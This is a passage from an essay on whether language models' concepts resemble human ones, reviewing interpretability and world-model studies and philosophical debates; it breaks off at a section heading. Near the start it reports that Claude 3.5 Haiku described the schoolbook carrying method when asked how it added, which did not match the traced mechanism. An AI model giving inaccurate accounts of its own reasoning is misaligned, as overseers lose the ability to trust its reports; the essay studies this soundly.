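General language models do arithmetic less tidily. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found several mechanisms working at once. One estimates the sum at about 92. Another uses only the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so these two results are enough to give the right answer. Beckmann and Queloz also mention a third mechanism, which gives the last two digits as 95.

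The estimate is an ordinary approximation, wrong by 3. The last-digit mechanism is exact but gives no information about size. Neither would add well alone, but each corrects the other's errors.

Anthropic also reported that when the model was asked how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. People add this way on paper, but the description doesn't match the mechanisms the researchers had traced in the model. A language model's explanations, like those of Norman's calculator users, are only indirect evidence of what happens inside, though here researchers could check the explanation against the mechanisms.

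Nikankin and colleagues studied arithmetic in several other language models in 2025. According to Freeborn's summary, the models relied on "a bag of heuristics" instead of memorising the sums or learning the general rule. Some heuristics respond to the approximate size of the result, and others to remainders, such as whether the result is even. The model gives the answer that the heuristics together make most likely. The study covered only numbers small enough for a model to process each as a single unit of text. It doesn't show how the models handle long numbers, or what happens when a model writes out its working or uses a calculator.

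The network that learned addition modulo 113 also combines several imperfect scores, so both heuristics and a rule can work by combining rough results. But all five of the network's circles apply the same procedure to every pair of numbers, so anyone who knows the procedure can predict that it will work on an untested pair. If a model instead uses a collection of heuristics that each cover certain cases, someone has to check whether the collection covers the new case.

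### Good and crude mechanisms together

Beckmann and Queloz think this mixture is typical of language models. They compare a model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. Some of the model's mechanisms reproduce memorised text, some rely on superficial patterns, and others apply rules as good as the one for addition modulo 113. Several contribute to each answer. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, Claude 3.5 uses one path that activates sports in general, including football, and another that leads from the name to basketball and suppresses the alternatives.

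Merullo and colleagues separated general mechanisms from specialised ones by measuring how much a small change to each part of a model increased its average error across many texts. Parts that matter for only a few texts have little effect on the average. When they removed those parts, the model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a passage it was given.

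Crude mechanisms can also override an accurate one. Researchers have found a circuit (a small part of a network that performs a specific computation) that correctly checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises. But other mechanisms, which respond to whether the statements are plausible, can overpower it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument with an implausible conclusion, such as "some apples are institutions".

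Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people use shortcuts too. They think the main difference is that people can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain many cases. This is plausible for science, but the difference may be smaller in everyday thinking. Physicists who fall back on impetus when hurried also seem to have kept a crude mechanism alongside a good one.

### Othello

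A network could have excellent features and still lack a coherent picture of its subject. For a network to have a world model, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) requires that a simple function can read the state of the world from the network's internal activity. A complicated function might compute that state itself. The world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function can get the same information from the input. Accuracy alone is not enough, because a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences.

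The best-known evidence for a world model comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. A single move can change discs all over the board, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square. In 2023, Kenneth Li's team trained a small network with the design of GPT-2, an early language model, to predict the next move from such lists. The team never gave it the rules or showed it a board. The network nearly always produced legal moves, even in games that began with an opening the team had left out of its training. That opening accounts for a quarter of all possible games.

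The team then tried to read the board from the network's activity with probes, small programs that learn to predict one fact from a list of internal numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. Linear probes did badly at finding black and white discs. More complex probes got as few as 1.7% of squares wrong, but they might have been computing much of the board themselves instead of reading it from the network. Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes recovered the whole board almost perfectly when trained to predict "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, because the network had recorded the board from the point of view of the player about to move.

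Both teams also changed the internal record of a disc without changing the list of moves, and the network then chose moves that were legal on the altered board. According to Freeborn, this worked even for boards that no real game could produce, which is hard to explain if the network had only memorised sequences. But other researchers found crude mechanisms in the same network, such as units that track how far the game has progressed and favour moves common at that stage. Nanda's team also found that the network relied less on its record of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler heuristics were enough by then.

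### A map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed that a network can pass the usual tests without having a coherent world model. They took the starting points and destinations of real taxi rides in Manhattan, generated routes between them and trained networks to predict the next turn. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets. The networks had up to 1.5 billion adjustable values and were trained only on directions.

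All three networks nearly always chose a legal turn, and a linear probe could usually read the current intersection from their activity. Vafa and colleagues added a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and the destination is the same, a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after either route. The table gives each network's score on this same-place test, where 1 is perfect, and the share of its routes that were valid with and without detours. The researchers created detours by replacing 10% of the network's turns with random legal ones.

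| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Same-place test | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

The first two networks gave excellent directions as long as nobody left the route. The third coped with detours, probably because its training data covered so many unusual places. The variety of the data seems to have mattered more than the quantity. The third network had the most data, but the second had about ten times as many routes as the first and handled detours no better.

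The researchers also tried to reconstruct the map implied by the third network's directions. Some streets on the reconstructed map pointed in impossible directions, and others would have needed flyovers. When the researchers added random mistakes to correct directions at the same rate as the network's own errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network was not just making occasional slips while following a good map. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, Keyon Vafa described the AI as "essentially reconstructing the map every time you take a turn". Wong and colleagues think that people also build temporary models for each problem, so the contradictions between one map and the next may be more peculiar to networks than the reconstruction is.

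Li's team had trained two Othello networks, one on random legal games and one on championship games, and both did well on the older tests. On the stricter tests, including the same-place test, the random-game network did well, but the championship network usually failed to recognise that two openings led to the same board. Beckmann and Queloz see a good sign in the championship network, because its choices depend on squares all over the board, as an expert's do. These observations could both be right, since a player can take the whole board into account and still treat the same position differently depending on how it arose.

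Vafa and colleagues also tested eight general language models, including GPT-4, on a puzzle about seating three people in three chairs. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. It scored 0.21 on the equivalent of the same-place test, and the eight models ranged from 0.08 to 0.53. This suggests that general language models, at least those of 2024, had the same kind of inconsistency as purpose-built networks.

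### Orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict where a planet would be, and Newton could also explain why. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network would be more like Kepler or Newton. They trained a purpose-built transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each represented as a sequence of positions of the planets and their sun. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions.

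The researchers then trained the network further, on a small number of examples, to output the gravitational force on each planet. Its predictions were poor, although a network that already relied on Newton's mechanics should learn this task easily, because the force follows from masses and distances by a short formula, F = Gm₁m₂/r². For each of five sets of solar systems, the researchers used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described the network's outputs. The five laws were all different, and in one the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law each time.

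The comparison somewhat favored the other system, which received the masses directly, while the network had to infer them from positions. A planet's mass is hard to infer this way because it barely affects the planet's path around a much heavier sun, even though the force on the planet depends on it. Missing information may therefore explain some of the network's failure, but it doesn't easily explain why three of the five laws left out distance altogether.

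The same study found that networks trained on Othello seemed to keep only as much of the board as was needed to choose a legal move. When the researchers trained one to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but its incorrect board often allowed the same legal moves as the real one. This approximation works well for choosing the next legal move but poorly for counting discs.

The network probably failed to recover the law of gravity because of how it learned, not because networks can't represent the law. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work in which a different type of network recovered Newton's law of gravitation after its designers had built in his laws of motion. Freeborn reports a similar contrast with Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. A system that fitted curves to the observed positions learned to predict where Mars would appear in the sky, but learned nothing about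 the shape of its orbit. A second system, which had to describe the orbit as an ellipse, found an eccentricity of 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days, close to the modern values of 0.093 and 687. But its designer had supplied the ellipse, which was Kepler's hardest step. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) returns to the orbit network, says the reason it failed is unclear, and investigates how such built-in assumptions, known as inductive biases, affect what a transformer learns.

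### Counting pulleys

Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, gave general language models a task about pulley systems that psychologists had used to study people's mental models. A system with a mechanical advantage of 2 halves the force needed to lift a weight but requires pulling twice as much rope. The advantage depends on how the ropes and pulleys connect, and some pulleys only redirect the rope. The models (two versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus) received the systems as drawing code, not as pictures.

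In the first of three experiments, the models estimated the mechanical advantage of 810 pulley systems, with true values from 1 to 5. They were right between 23% and 26% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. But their estimates tended to rise with the true value, and irrelevant details such as rope thickness had little effect on them. The best predictor of an estimate was the number of pulleys, so the models seem to have relied largely on counting them. This is a sensible approximation because systems with more pulleys usually have a greater mechanical advantage.

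The second experiment paired each working system with a jumble of the same parts. The models picked the working system 81% of the time on average, but their explanations were often wrong. In one case, GPT-4 chose correctly but gave as its reason that the system had more pulleys, when both had three.

In the third experiment, the useless system looked properly connected but transferred no force to the weight. The average accuracy of the two models tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, fell to 51%, which is what guessing would produce. GPT-4o scored 55%, but its success on a pair did not carry over when the researchers swapped left and right.

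Robertson and Wolff conclude that the models had some representation of how the parts were arranged, but that it was too coarse for working out how force passed through the system. The experiments had no human participants, and few people could judge a pulley system from drawing code, so the results show where the models' approximation failed but not whether a person's would have been more accurate. Current models are much more capable than those in the study, and might do better or fail on harder systems.

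### Fractured understanding

Freeborn offers a general explanation for these uneven results. In a common type of network, each unit adds up its inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. The whole network therefore computes a function made of flat pieces. Within each region of possible inputs, the function is f(x) = Ax + b, with values of A and b that differ between regions. Training adjusts the pieces until together they fit the data.

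For example, ten straight lines can copy the law for falling objects, d = 4.9t² (in metres and seconds), over the first two seconds with an error of no more than about 5 centimetres. But if the last line is extended to four seconds, it gives a fall of 57 metres, while the law gives 78. Testing the copy over the first two seconds, where it has data, would not reveal this error.

An approximation made of flat pieces can still match a global property of a shape exactly. Freeborn trained a small network on points in and around a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut. The surface it learned was made of flat pieces but had exactly one hole, even though none of the training examples contained information about holes.

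For Freeborn, a system understands a property of something if it has an internal model that tracks the property without memorising the data, has a stable connection to the thing, and can produce roughly correct predictions. Networks often meet this standard, but their understanding tends to be "fractured". They use many pieces that are each reliable locally instead of a few general principles, and their internal variables often don't match the natural variables of the subject. A small change in the input can move the network from a piece that works to one that doesn't.

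Freeborn argues that a flexible network can fit its data equally well with a patchwork or a general rule, and that training by small improvements will often reach a patchwork first. Once the patchwork predicts well, the usual training objective provides little pressure to replace it. The network that learned addition modulo 113 got that pressure from the penalty on large weights.

Freeborn doesn't think fractured understanding clearly separates networks from people. A physicist catching a ball probably relies on a mixture of overlapping regularities rather than Newton's laws, and would likely miss on the moon. diSessa's account of intuitive physics as "knowledge in pieces" describes people in much the same way.

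The flat-pieces picture is exact only for networks with simple units like these, but language models often use smoother units and other kinds of computation. Freeborn leaves language models for later work, because someone would first have to show that they understand language, and then that this gives them an understanding of the world. The hypothesis is that understanding is often fractured, with exceptions allowed, which makes it hard to refute. Its most useful part is probably the prediction that networks become less fractured when training favours compact solutions or when designers build in the right variables.

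### Accuracy and mechanism

These experiments make it hard to treat accuracy as a single quantity. The network trained on shortest routes was 99% accurate for a driver who followed its directions and 8% accurate for one who often had to leave the route. Comparing the accuracy of its concept of Manhattan with that of a taxi driver's therefore means little unless the task is specified. The accuracy of people's concepts also depends on the task, as Lawson's cyclists showed, so people and models are alike in this way, though it makes them harder to compare.

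The comparison of mechanisms is even less settled. Networks can reach the same answers by memorising, by combining heuristics or by applying a general rule, and one network may do all three. It therefore makes sense to compare mechanisms on a particular task, but not for language models in general. Even on a particular task, researchers usually know much more about how the network does it than about how people do. They can trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, but have no comparable trace of a person doing the sum. The unusual mechanisms in language models might therefore seem less like human ones than they are.

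None of this evidence directly concerns grounding. Steering shows that a feature controls what Claude writes about the Golden Gate Bridge, and the result would be the same whether the feature was about the bridge itself or only about descriptions and pictures of it.

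## If both are approximate, are they of the same kind?

People's concepts and language models' concepts are both imperfect, sometimes in similar ways. diSessa's students explained motion with fragments of knowledge that didn't fit together, and networks trained on shortest routes through Manhattan gave directions that fit no real map. These similarities don't by themselves show that human and model concepts are the same kind of thing. Several prominent researchers have argued for something close to that conclusion, usually in reply to critics who treat a model's mistakes as proof that it understands nothing.

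### Confabulation

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, thinks that a language model's false statements make it more like a person. Researchers usually call these statements hallucinations, but Hinton prefers "confabulation", the psychologists' word for filling gaps in memory with invented details and believing them. On his account, brains and networks store connection strengths, not recordings of the past. They use these connection strengths to generate a plausible answer to a question, so both sometimes invent details and report them as confidently as true ones.

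Stellar Moments' *Hinton living with alien beings*, a summary of one of the talks, gives John Dean's Watergate testimony as one of Hinton's examples. Dean, President Nixon's lawyer, testified about meetings in the Oval Office without knowing that Nixon had taped them. The psychologist Ulric Neisser later compared the testimony with the recordings. Dean had attributed remarks to the wrong people and apparently made up some details, but Neisser thought he was right about the cover-up as a whole.

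In a 2023 talk in Toronto, Hinton used the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as another example of human confabulation. He said Marcus was making up how language models work when he described them as pasting together text from the web. In *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, Marcus replied that people make plenty of errors but rarely invent things wholesale. ChatGPT had claimed that Marcus owned a pet chicken called Henrietta, perhaps because an illustrator named Gary Oswalt had worked on a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. Marcus said he had never met a person who would invent such a thing, except as a joke. He added that one kind of error can have many causes, so similar errors don't show that similar mechanisms produced them.

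Marcus's first point seems too strong. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked for their reasons. Most people didn't notice the swap, and many explained a choice they had not made. So healthy adults do invent things, at least about their own reasons. Dean's inventions also concerned meetings he had attended, while nothing in Marcus's life corresponded to Henrietta. But this could be a difference in how well memory constrains invention, which would be a difference in degree.

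Marcus's second point, that similar errors can have different causes, is stronger, and no list of human confabulations can answer it. But it also limits his own argument, because by the same reasoning, errors that look different can have the same cause. The strangeness of the Henrietta error therefore doesn't show that the model's mechanism is unlike a person's.

Hinton also has an argument that doesn't depend on mistakes. He told Mounk in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence* that a table of common phrases is enough to guess that "chips" will follow "fish and", but that a system has to understand what the writer is saying to predict the next word really well, particularly if that word begins the answer to a question. He concluded that training a model to predict words forces it to understand them.

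The experiments with purpose-built networks count against the claim that good prediction forces a network to represent its subject. The orbit network predicted positions without recovering the law of gravity, and the Manhattan network trained on shortest routes gave good directions from an incoherent map. Training for good prediction encourages a network to represent its subject, but how strongly depends on what the training data and objective reward.

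Hinton called it "a huge open question" whether brains and models learn in the same way. He estimated that a brain has about a hundred trillion connections but only two billion seconds of life to learn from, while the largest models have about a trillion connections and trillions of examples. Training therefore has to fit a great deal of knowledge into comparatively few connections, while a brain has many connections but must learn from little experience.

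### The exchange in *Nature*

Critics often call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they recombine patterns from their training text without understanding it. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks replied in *Nature* that human intelligence might itself be a sophisticated stochastic parrot, since any intelligence has to extract structure from correlations in data. They concluded that current language models already have general intelligence in the sense that individual people do. According to Johnson, who reported on the article for the University of California, they also argue that hallucination shouldn't disqualify machines from being intelligent, since false memories and cognitive biases don't disqualify people.

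They judge people and machines by the same behavioural evidence. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they point out that nobody looks inside other people's heads to check for understanding. We infer it from conversation and problem-solving, and they think we should do the same for artificial systems.

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks hold that intelligence need not follow the human design, and Bergen told Johnson that language models learned about the world "through processes unlike human learning". They are defending a claim about ability, so someone could accept their whole argument and still think that the mechanism or grounding of human concepts differs in kind from that of model concepts.

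The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on the Daily Nous article, objected to relying on behaviour. In principle, a large enough look-up table could answer anything a person typed, but nobody would call it intelligent. When we hear a sensible answer from another person, we also know that a human brain produced it, presumably in much the way our own brains do. Maudlin compared judging by behaviour to judging at a glance that something in a grocery store is fruit. A glance is usually enough, but not if you know that many people have been making convincing imitations.

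Maudlin's table would have to be larger than the visible universe, so no real model can be one. He accepted this but replied that the table still shows that a system could produce good output without intelligence. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether actual language models do so. Researchers who have looked inside networks have found memorised answers, rough heuristics and general rules, often in the same network, so a model is at least partly unlike Maudlin's table.

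Vannacci (2026) argued in a letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, that people and models are not comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, but engineers built language models and know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of word prediction. In Vannacci's view, this principle is enough to explain what models do without assuming that they understand anything.

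But knowing how a network was trained doesn't by itself tell us what it learned. Nanda's team knew exactly how their small network had been trained, but still had to examine its internal workings to discover that it added by rotation. The training procedure would have been the same if the network had only memorised the answers. Similarly, natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, which explains why people have brains but doesn't show that people never understand anything. Vannacci is right that models have a known origin, but knowing a mechanism's origin can't by itself rule out understanding.

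A third reply also appeared in *Nature*, with a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus repeat the point that different processes can produce similar behaviour, citing a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could sort new photographs too, but few psychologists would conclude that they had the human concept of a person.

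Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also argue that the systems of early 2026 were too unreliable and too dependent on people to be generally intelligent. They played down the models' solutions to mathematical problems as the products of fast searching and recombining. AI has since proved much harder and more famous results, so this part of their case is out of date. Their pigeon example still applies, because even perfect performance would leave the question of mechanism open.

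### Useful falsehoods

The view that human and model concepts differ only in degree gets better support from science than from everyday mistakes, because scientists use falsehoods on purpose and seem to understand more as a result. In *True Enough* (2017), the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls these "felicitous falsehoods". She argues that an idealisation such as the ideal gas law helps us understand real gases because it exemplifies a feature they share with it. The law shows how pressure depends on temperature and volume, and leaves out everything that would obscure this. No gas obeys it exactly, but it is "true enough" for purposes where the difference doesn't matter.

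Elgin also uses the history of astronomy. Copernicus thought that the Earth travels around the sun in a circle, and Kepler replaced the circle with an ellipse. Both clearly improved on Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre. Yet if only true beliefs could contribute to understanding, Copernicus's central claim about the Earth's path would contribute nothing.

Angela Potochnik explains in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) why scientists need falsehoods. Any event has far more causes than a person can keep track of, so a scientist who wants to see one causal pattern has to distort or ignore the other causes. Which falsehoods help depends on the scientist's question and on the limits of human minds. A language model whose limits differ from ours would benefit from different falsehoods, so its concepts might simplify the world in unfamiliar ways even if it understood the world well.

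In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), Henk de Regt puts more emphasis on skill. He considers a theory intelligible to scientists if they can see roughly what it implies without an exact calculation. For example, someone who grasps the theory of gases can tell that heating a sealed container raises the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. For de Regt, understanding a phenomenon means having an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is internally consistent.

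If any of these accounts is right, a model's concepts can be false in detail and still provide understanding. It doesn't follow that they do, because each account requires more than usefulness. For example, the network trained on shortest routes through Manhattan seems to fail de Regt's consistency requirement.

Other philosophers think that understanding requires the central beliefs to be true. Jonathan Kvanvig (2003) allowed errors in minor details, so someone with a few dates wrong may still understand why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America, but someone mistaken about the main causes does not. Michael Strevens's account of idealisations fits this view. Textbook derivations of Boyle's law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume, often assume that molecules never collide with one another. This is false, but Strevens interprets it as expressing the true claim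 that collisions make no difference to the law.

Requiring a true core would disqualify some of what researchers have found in models. The models that largely counted pulleys, for example, had a useful approximation with a false core. But it would also disqualify the students who drew curved paths for the ball, if they really believed in impetus. Because the requirement rules out bad concepts in both groups, it doesn't separate people from models.

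A more promising difference lies in how scientists handle their idealisations. A chemist who uses the ideal gas law usually knows that it fails at high pressure and switches to another equation. The pulley-counting models gave no sign of detecting when counting would give the wrong answer. But the people who thought they understood bicycles moderately well, and drew ones that couldn't steer, gave no sign of knowing where their understanding failed either. Even scientists are not always as careful as the chemist. Potochnik describes idealisation in science as "rampant and unchecked" because researchers often make little effort to remove or control it. The chemist has training in a particular field, which most people lack for most of their concepts.

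### What would show a shared kind?

The argument from science rebuts the claim that imperfect concepts are not real concepts, but it does not show that human and model concepts are the same kind of thing. A street map and a weather forecast are both useful approximations, yet they differ in more than their amount of error.

Two things can share many properties and still be of different kinds. Putnam discussed the example of jade, which people had traded and carved for centuries before chemists found that the name covered two minerals. Jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium, and nephrite is a silicate of calcium and magnesium. They look and feel much alike, although their structures differ.

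Shared mistakes are better evidence of a shared mechanism than shared success. Two students may give the same correct answers because they both know the subject, but if they make the same peculiar mistakes, a teacher will suspect a common source. Similarly, if people and models fail on the same questions for no obvious reason, that is some evidence that they work in the same way.

But models may make the same errors as people because they copy them. Models learn from text that people wrote, mistakes included, so a model could repeat a human error without sharing the process that produced it. The best evidence would therefore combine matching errors with an experiment on the mechanism behind them. Researchers have recently looked for both, with conflicting results.

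### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that models misunderstand concepts in ways that no person would. They call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were elaborate facades with nothing behind them. Their argument starts with exams, which can test a concept with a few questions because students misunderstand it in a small number of predictable ways. For example, a student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

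Mancoridis and colleagues make this precise. Let X be all the strings of text relevant to a concept, such as definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each string in X the value 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. People's possible interpretations form a set F_h, and a "keystone" is a smallest set of questions S such that any f in F_h that agrees with f\* on all of S must be f\*, so nobody with a human misunderstanding could get every keystone question right. If a model's interpretation agrees with f\* on all of S but differs from it elsewhere, the model has potemkin understanding, and the questions in S are not a valid test for it.

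The main keystone was definitions. Seven models had to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. The models then had to say whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example that met certain constraints, and edit a passage so that it did or didn't fit the concept. Separately, each model had to produce an example or a non-example, and then judge in a new conversation whether it was an example of the concept.

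The table shows how often each model made errors. The first three columns cover only concepts the model had defined correctly. The original study doubled the figures in the first and last columns so that guessing would score 1. This table gives them as ordinary error rates, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Recognising examples | Producing examples | Editing | Misjudging its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
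| Llama-3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude-3.5 | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of answers. They also tried requiring some correct classifications, as well as the definition, before crediting a model with understanding, but models that passed did only modestly better on further questions.

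The study's main weakness is that it reports no comparable results for people. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of failures that they think people would not make, but this is a judgement, and their conclusion depends on it. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. It also criticises the material for psychological biases, which consisted of 40 posts from a Reddit forum that behavioural scientists had labelled, and calls the doubled figures misleading. The post still treats the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, and guesses that people's error rates would be lower. (It halves all the figures in the first three columns, although Mancoridis and colleagues say that they doubled only those for recognising examples.)

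Some tasks test skill as well as understanding. Many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet can't write one in correct metre. Recognising examples is a fairer test, but without human results it's hard to say whether 24% to 33% is a lot, especially when the examples are Reddit posts that experts had to label.

Mancoridis and colleagues also ran an automatic test in which models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. The grades were wrong 31% of the time, again after undoing the doubling. The researchers treat this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model may also approve its own wrong answers. But a person who makes a slip and catches it on rereading would fail this test too. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may make fewer of these errors.

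### Soup, stew and even numbers

In 2013, the psychologist Gary Lupyan found that people who could correctly state what makes a number even still sometimes classed 798 as odd, and that many who got it right said 798 was "less even" than 400. This is a counterexample to the claim that people who can define a concept can also use it. The definition is enough to classify every number correctly, but people don't always use it, and seem to rely partly on how a typical even number looks.

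In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios, each with two possible endings. In one, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the participant has to say where the painting is now. The answer is still north, and it would be the same for a city. But people were right 58% of the time about nearby things such as paintings and 64% of the time about distant ones such as cities, and models showed a similar difference.

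Some of the effects were much larger. When Ali turned on the stove while coffee was on the table, 79% of people correctly said that the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew on the table. The errors were also fairly stable. In a second group of 70 people, those who had got a question wrong were much more likely to get it wrong again, and some defended their answers.

A few of these answers may have been reasonable. Speakers usually have a reason to mention a stove, so a listener might assume Ali was heating the stew. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the scenarios are somewhat ambiguous. Even so, people and models responded to the same irrelevant details. Across the 22 combinations of scenario type and question format, people's accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly the most human-like model, Gemma-4-12b, preferred the right answer.

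Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the mechanism. A model's attention layers contain many components called heads. They took each head's activity from an altered scenario and put it into the original one. If changing "north" to "south" had the larger effect on the model's answer, they counted the head as sensitive to abstract structure. If changing "painting" to "mountain", which should not affect the answer, had the larger effect, they counted it as sensitive to content.

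When Studdiford and Lupyan switched off the attention heads most sensitive to content, the model's pattern of answers became much less like people's. Switching off the abstract heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. The model therefore answered like people largely because of mechanisms that responded to irrelevant content. Studdiford and Lupyan think that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning, so it makes little sense to say that models only match patterns while people really reason.

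This is good evidence about the models but weaker evidence about people, because nobody can switch off the corresponding parts of a human brain and see which answers change. Studdiford and Lupyan checked that the match didn't come only from how common the words were, but the models could still have picked up assumptions about stew and stoves from text that people wrote. The results also don't show that either group lacks abstract models of the world, since the researchers found abstract heads in the language models, and people can see the mistake about the painting when they stop to think.

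The strongest models fit the pattern less well. People were right 71% of the time overall, DeepSeek-R1 90% and GPT-5.2 87%, and these two models were also less human-like in which questions they got wrong. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar difference on standard tests of judgement. In one test, participants repeatedly guess which of two outcomes will come next. If a light is green 70% of the time and red 30%, always guessing green is right 70% of the time, while guessing green on 70% of turns and red on the rest is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). All the models chose the more likely outcome, but only 30% of the people did. In another scenario, typically about 45% of people refuse a vaccine because they would rather risk harm by doing nothing than by acting. The models refused between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time.

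The evidence from errors is therefore mixed. Some models share many human mistakes, but at least in Studdiford and Lupyan's scenarios, the most accurate ones share fewer. If model concepts differed from human concepts only in degree, one might expect the best models to resemble the most careful people. They may instead reach the right answers by a different process. Error patterns alone can't distinguish these possibilities, because accurate systems make few errors to compare.

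### Seven claimed differences

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue that even if models and people gave the same answers, this would do little to settle whether their concepts are of the same kind. They divide human judgement into seven stages, from taking in a situation to making a final judgement, and claim that models do something fundamentally different at each.

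| Claimed difference | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social experience | Start from text |
| Parsing | Divide a situation into objects, people and intentions | Divide text into fragments of words |
| Experience | Draw on memories, intuitive physics and psychology, and learned concepts | Draw on statistical associations between words |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals that guide judgement | Have no aims of their own |
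| Causality | Reason about causes and about what would have happened otherwise | Rely on correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Can't monitor uncertainty and must produce an answer |
| Value | Make judgements that reflect their identity and have real stakes | Predict words, with nothing at stake |

Someone who hears "say that again and see what happens" will usually recognize the threat by the speaker's voice and face, which a transcript leaves out. Quattrociocchi and colleagues suggest that a model might split "therapist" into "the" and "rapist", to show how differently models divide up their input.

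The list mixes several kinds of difference. Grounding and part of experience concern how bodies and perception connect a concept to the world. Parsing, causality and metacognition concern how thinking works. Motivation and value concern what a thinker wants, and someone could doubt that a model wants anything while accepting that it has a good concept of a triangle.

The claims about mechanism are the easiest to check, and some are too strong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that language models work with statistical regularities in text and not with "representations of the world". But the Othello networks kept an internal record of the board and used it to choose moves. So a network can predict sequences and also represent what they describe, although this doesn't show that a general language model has an equally good record of anything.

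Their formal argument has a similar problem. They describe a model's output as a random walk on a graph of words. At each step, the model uses the words so far to assign a probability to every possible next word, then picks one. They conclude that the model has no concepts to guide it, only regions of high probability. But the random walk describes only how the model picks a word once it has the probabilities, not how it calculates them. A table of memorised phrases and a program that works out the laws of motion could both produce the probabilities for such a walk.

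The comparison of parsing matches an early stage in the model with a later one in humans. A model first splits text into fragments, and later layers combine them, as when information from "Golden Gate" reaches the word "bridge". A fairer human counterpart would be the eye turning light into nerve signals, which doesn't identify people or intentions either.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues have more support on causality. They report that models do substantially worse when asked about unfamiliar or hypothetical causal relationships, and the orbit network's failure to find the law of gravity also supports their view. But a network that sometimes relies on correlations may represent causes at other times, so the evidence doesn't show that models never do.

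### Are these differences in calibration?

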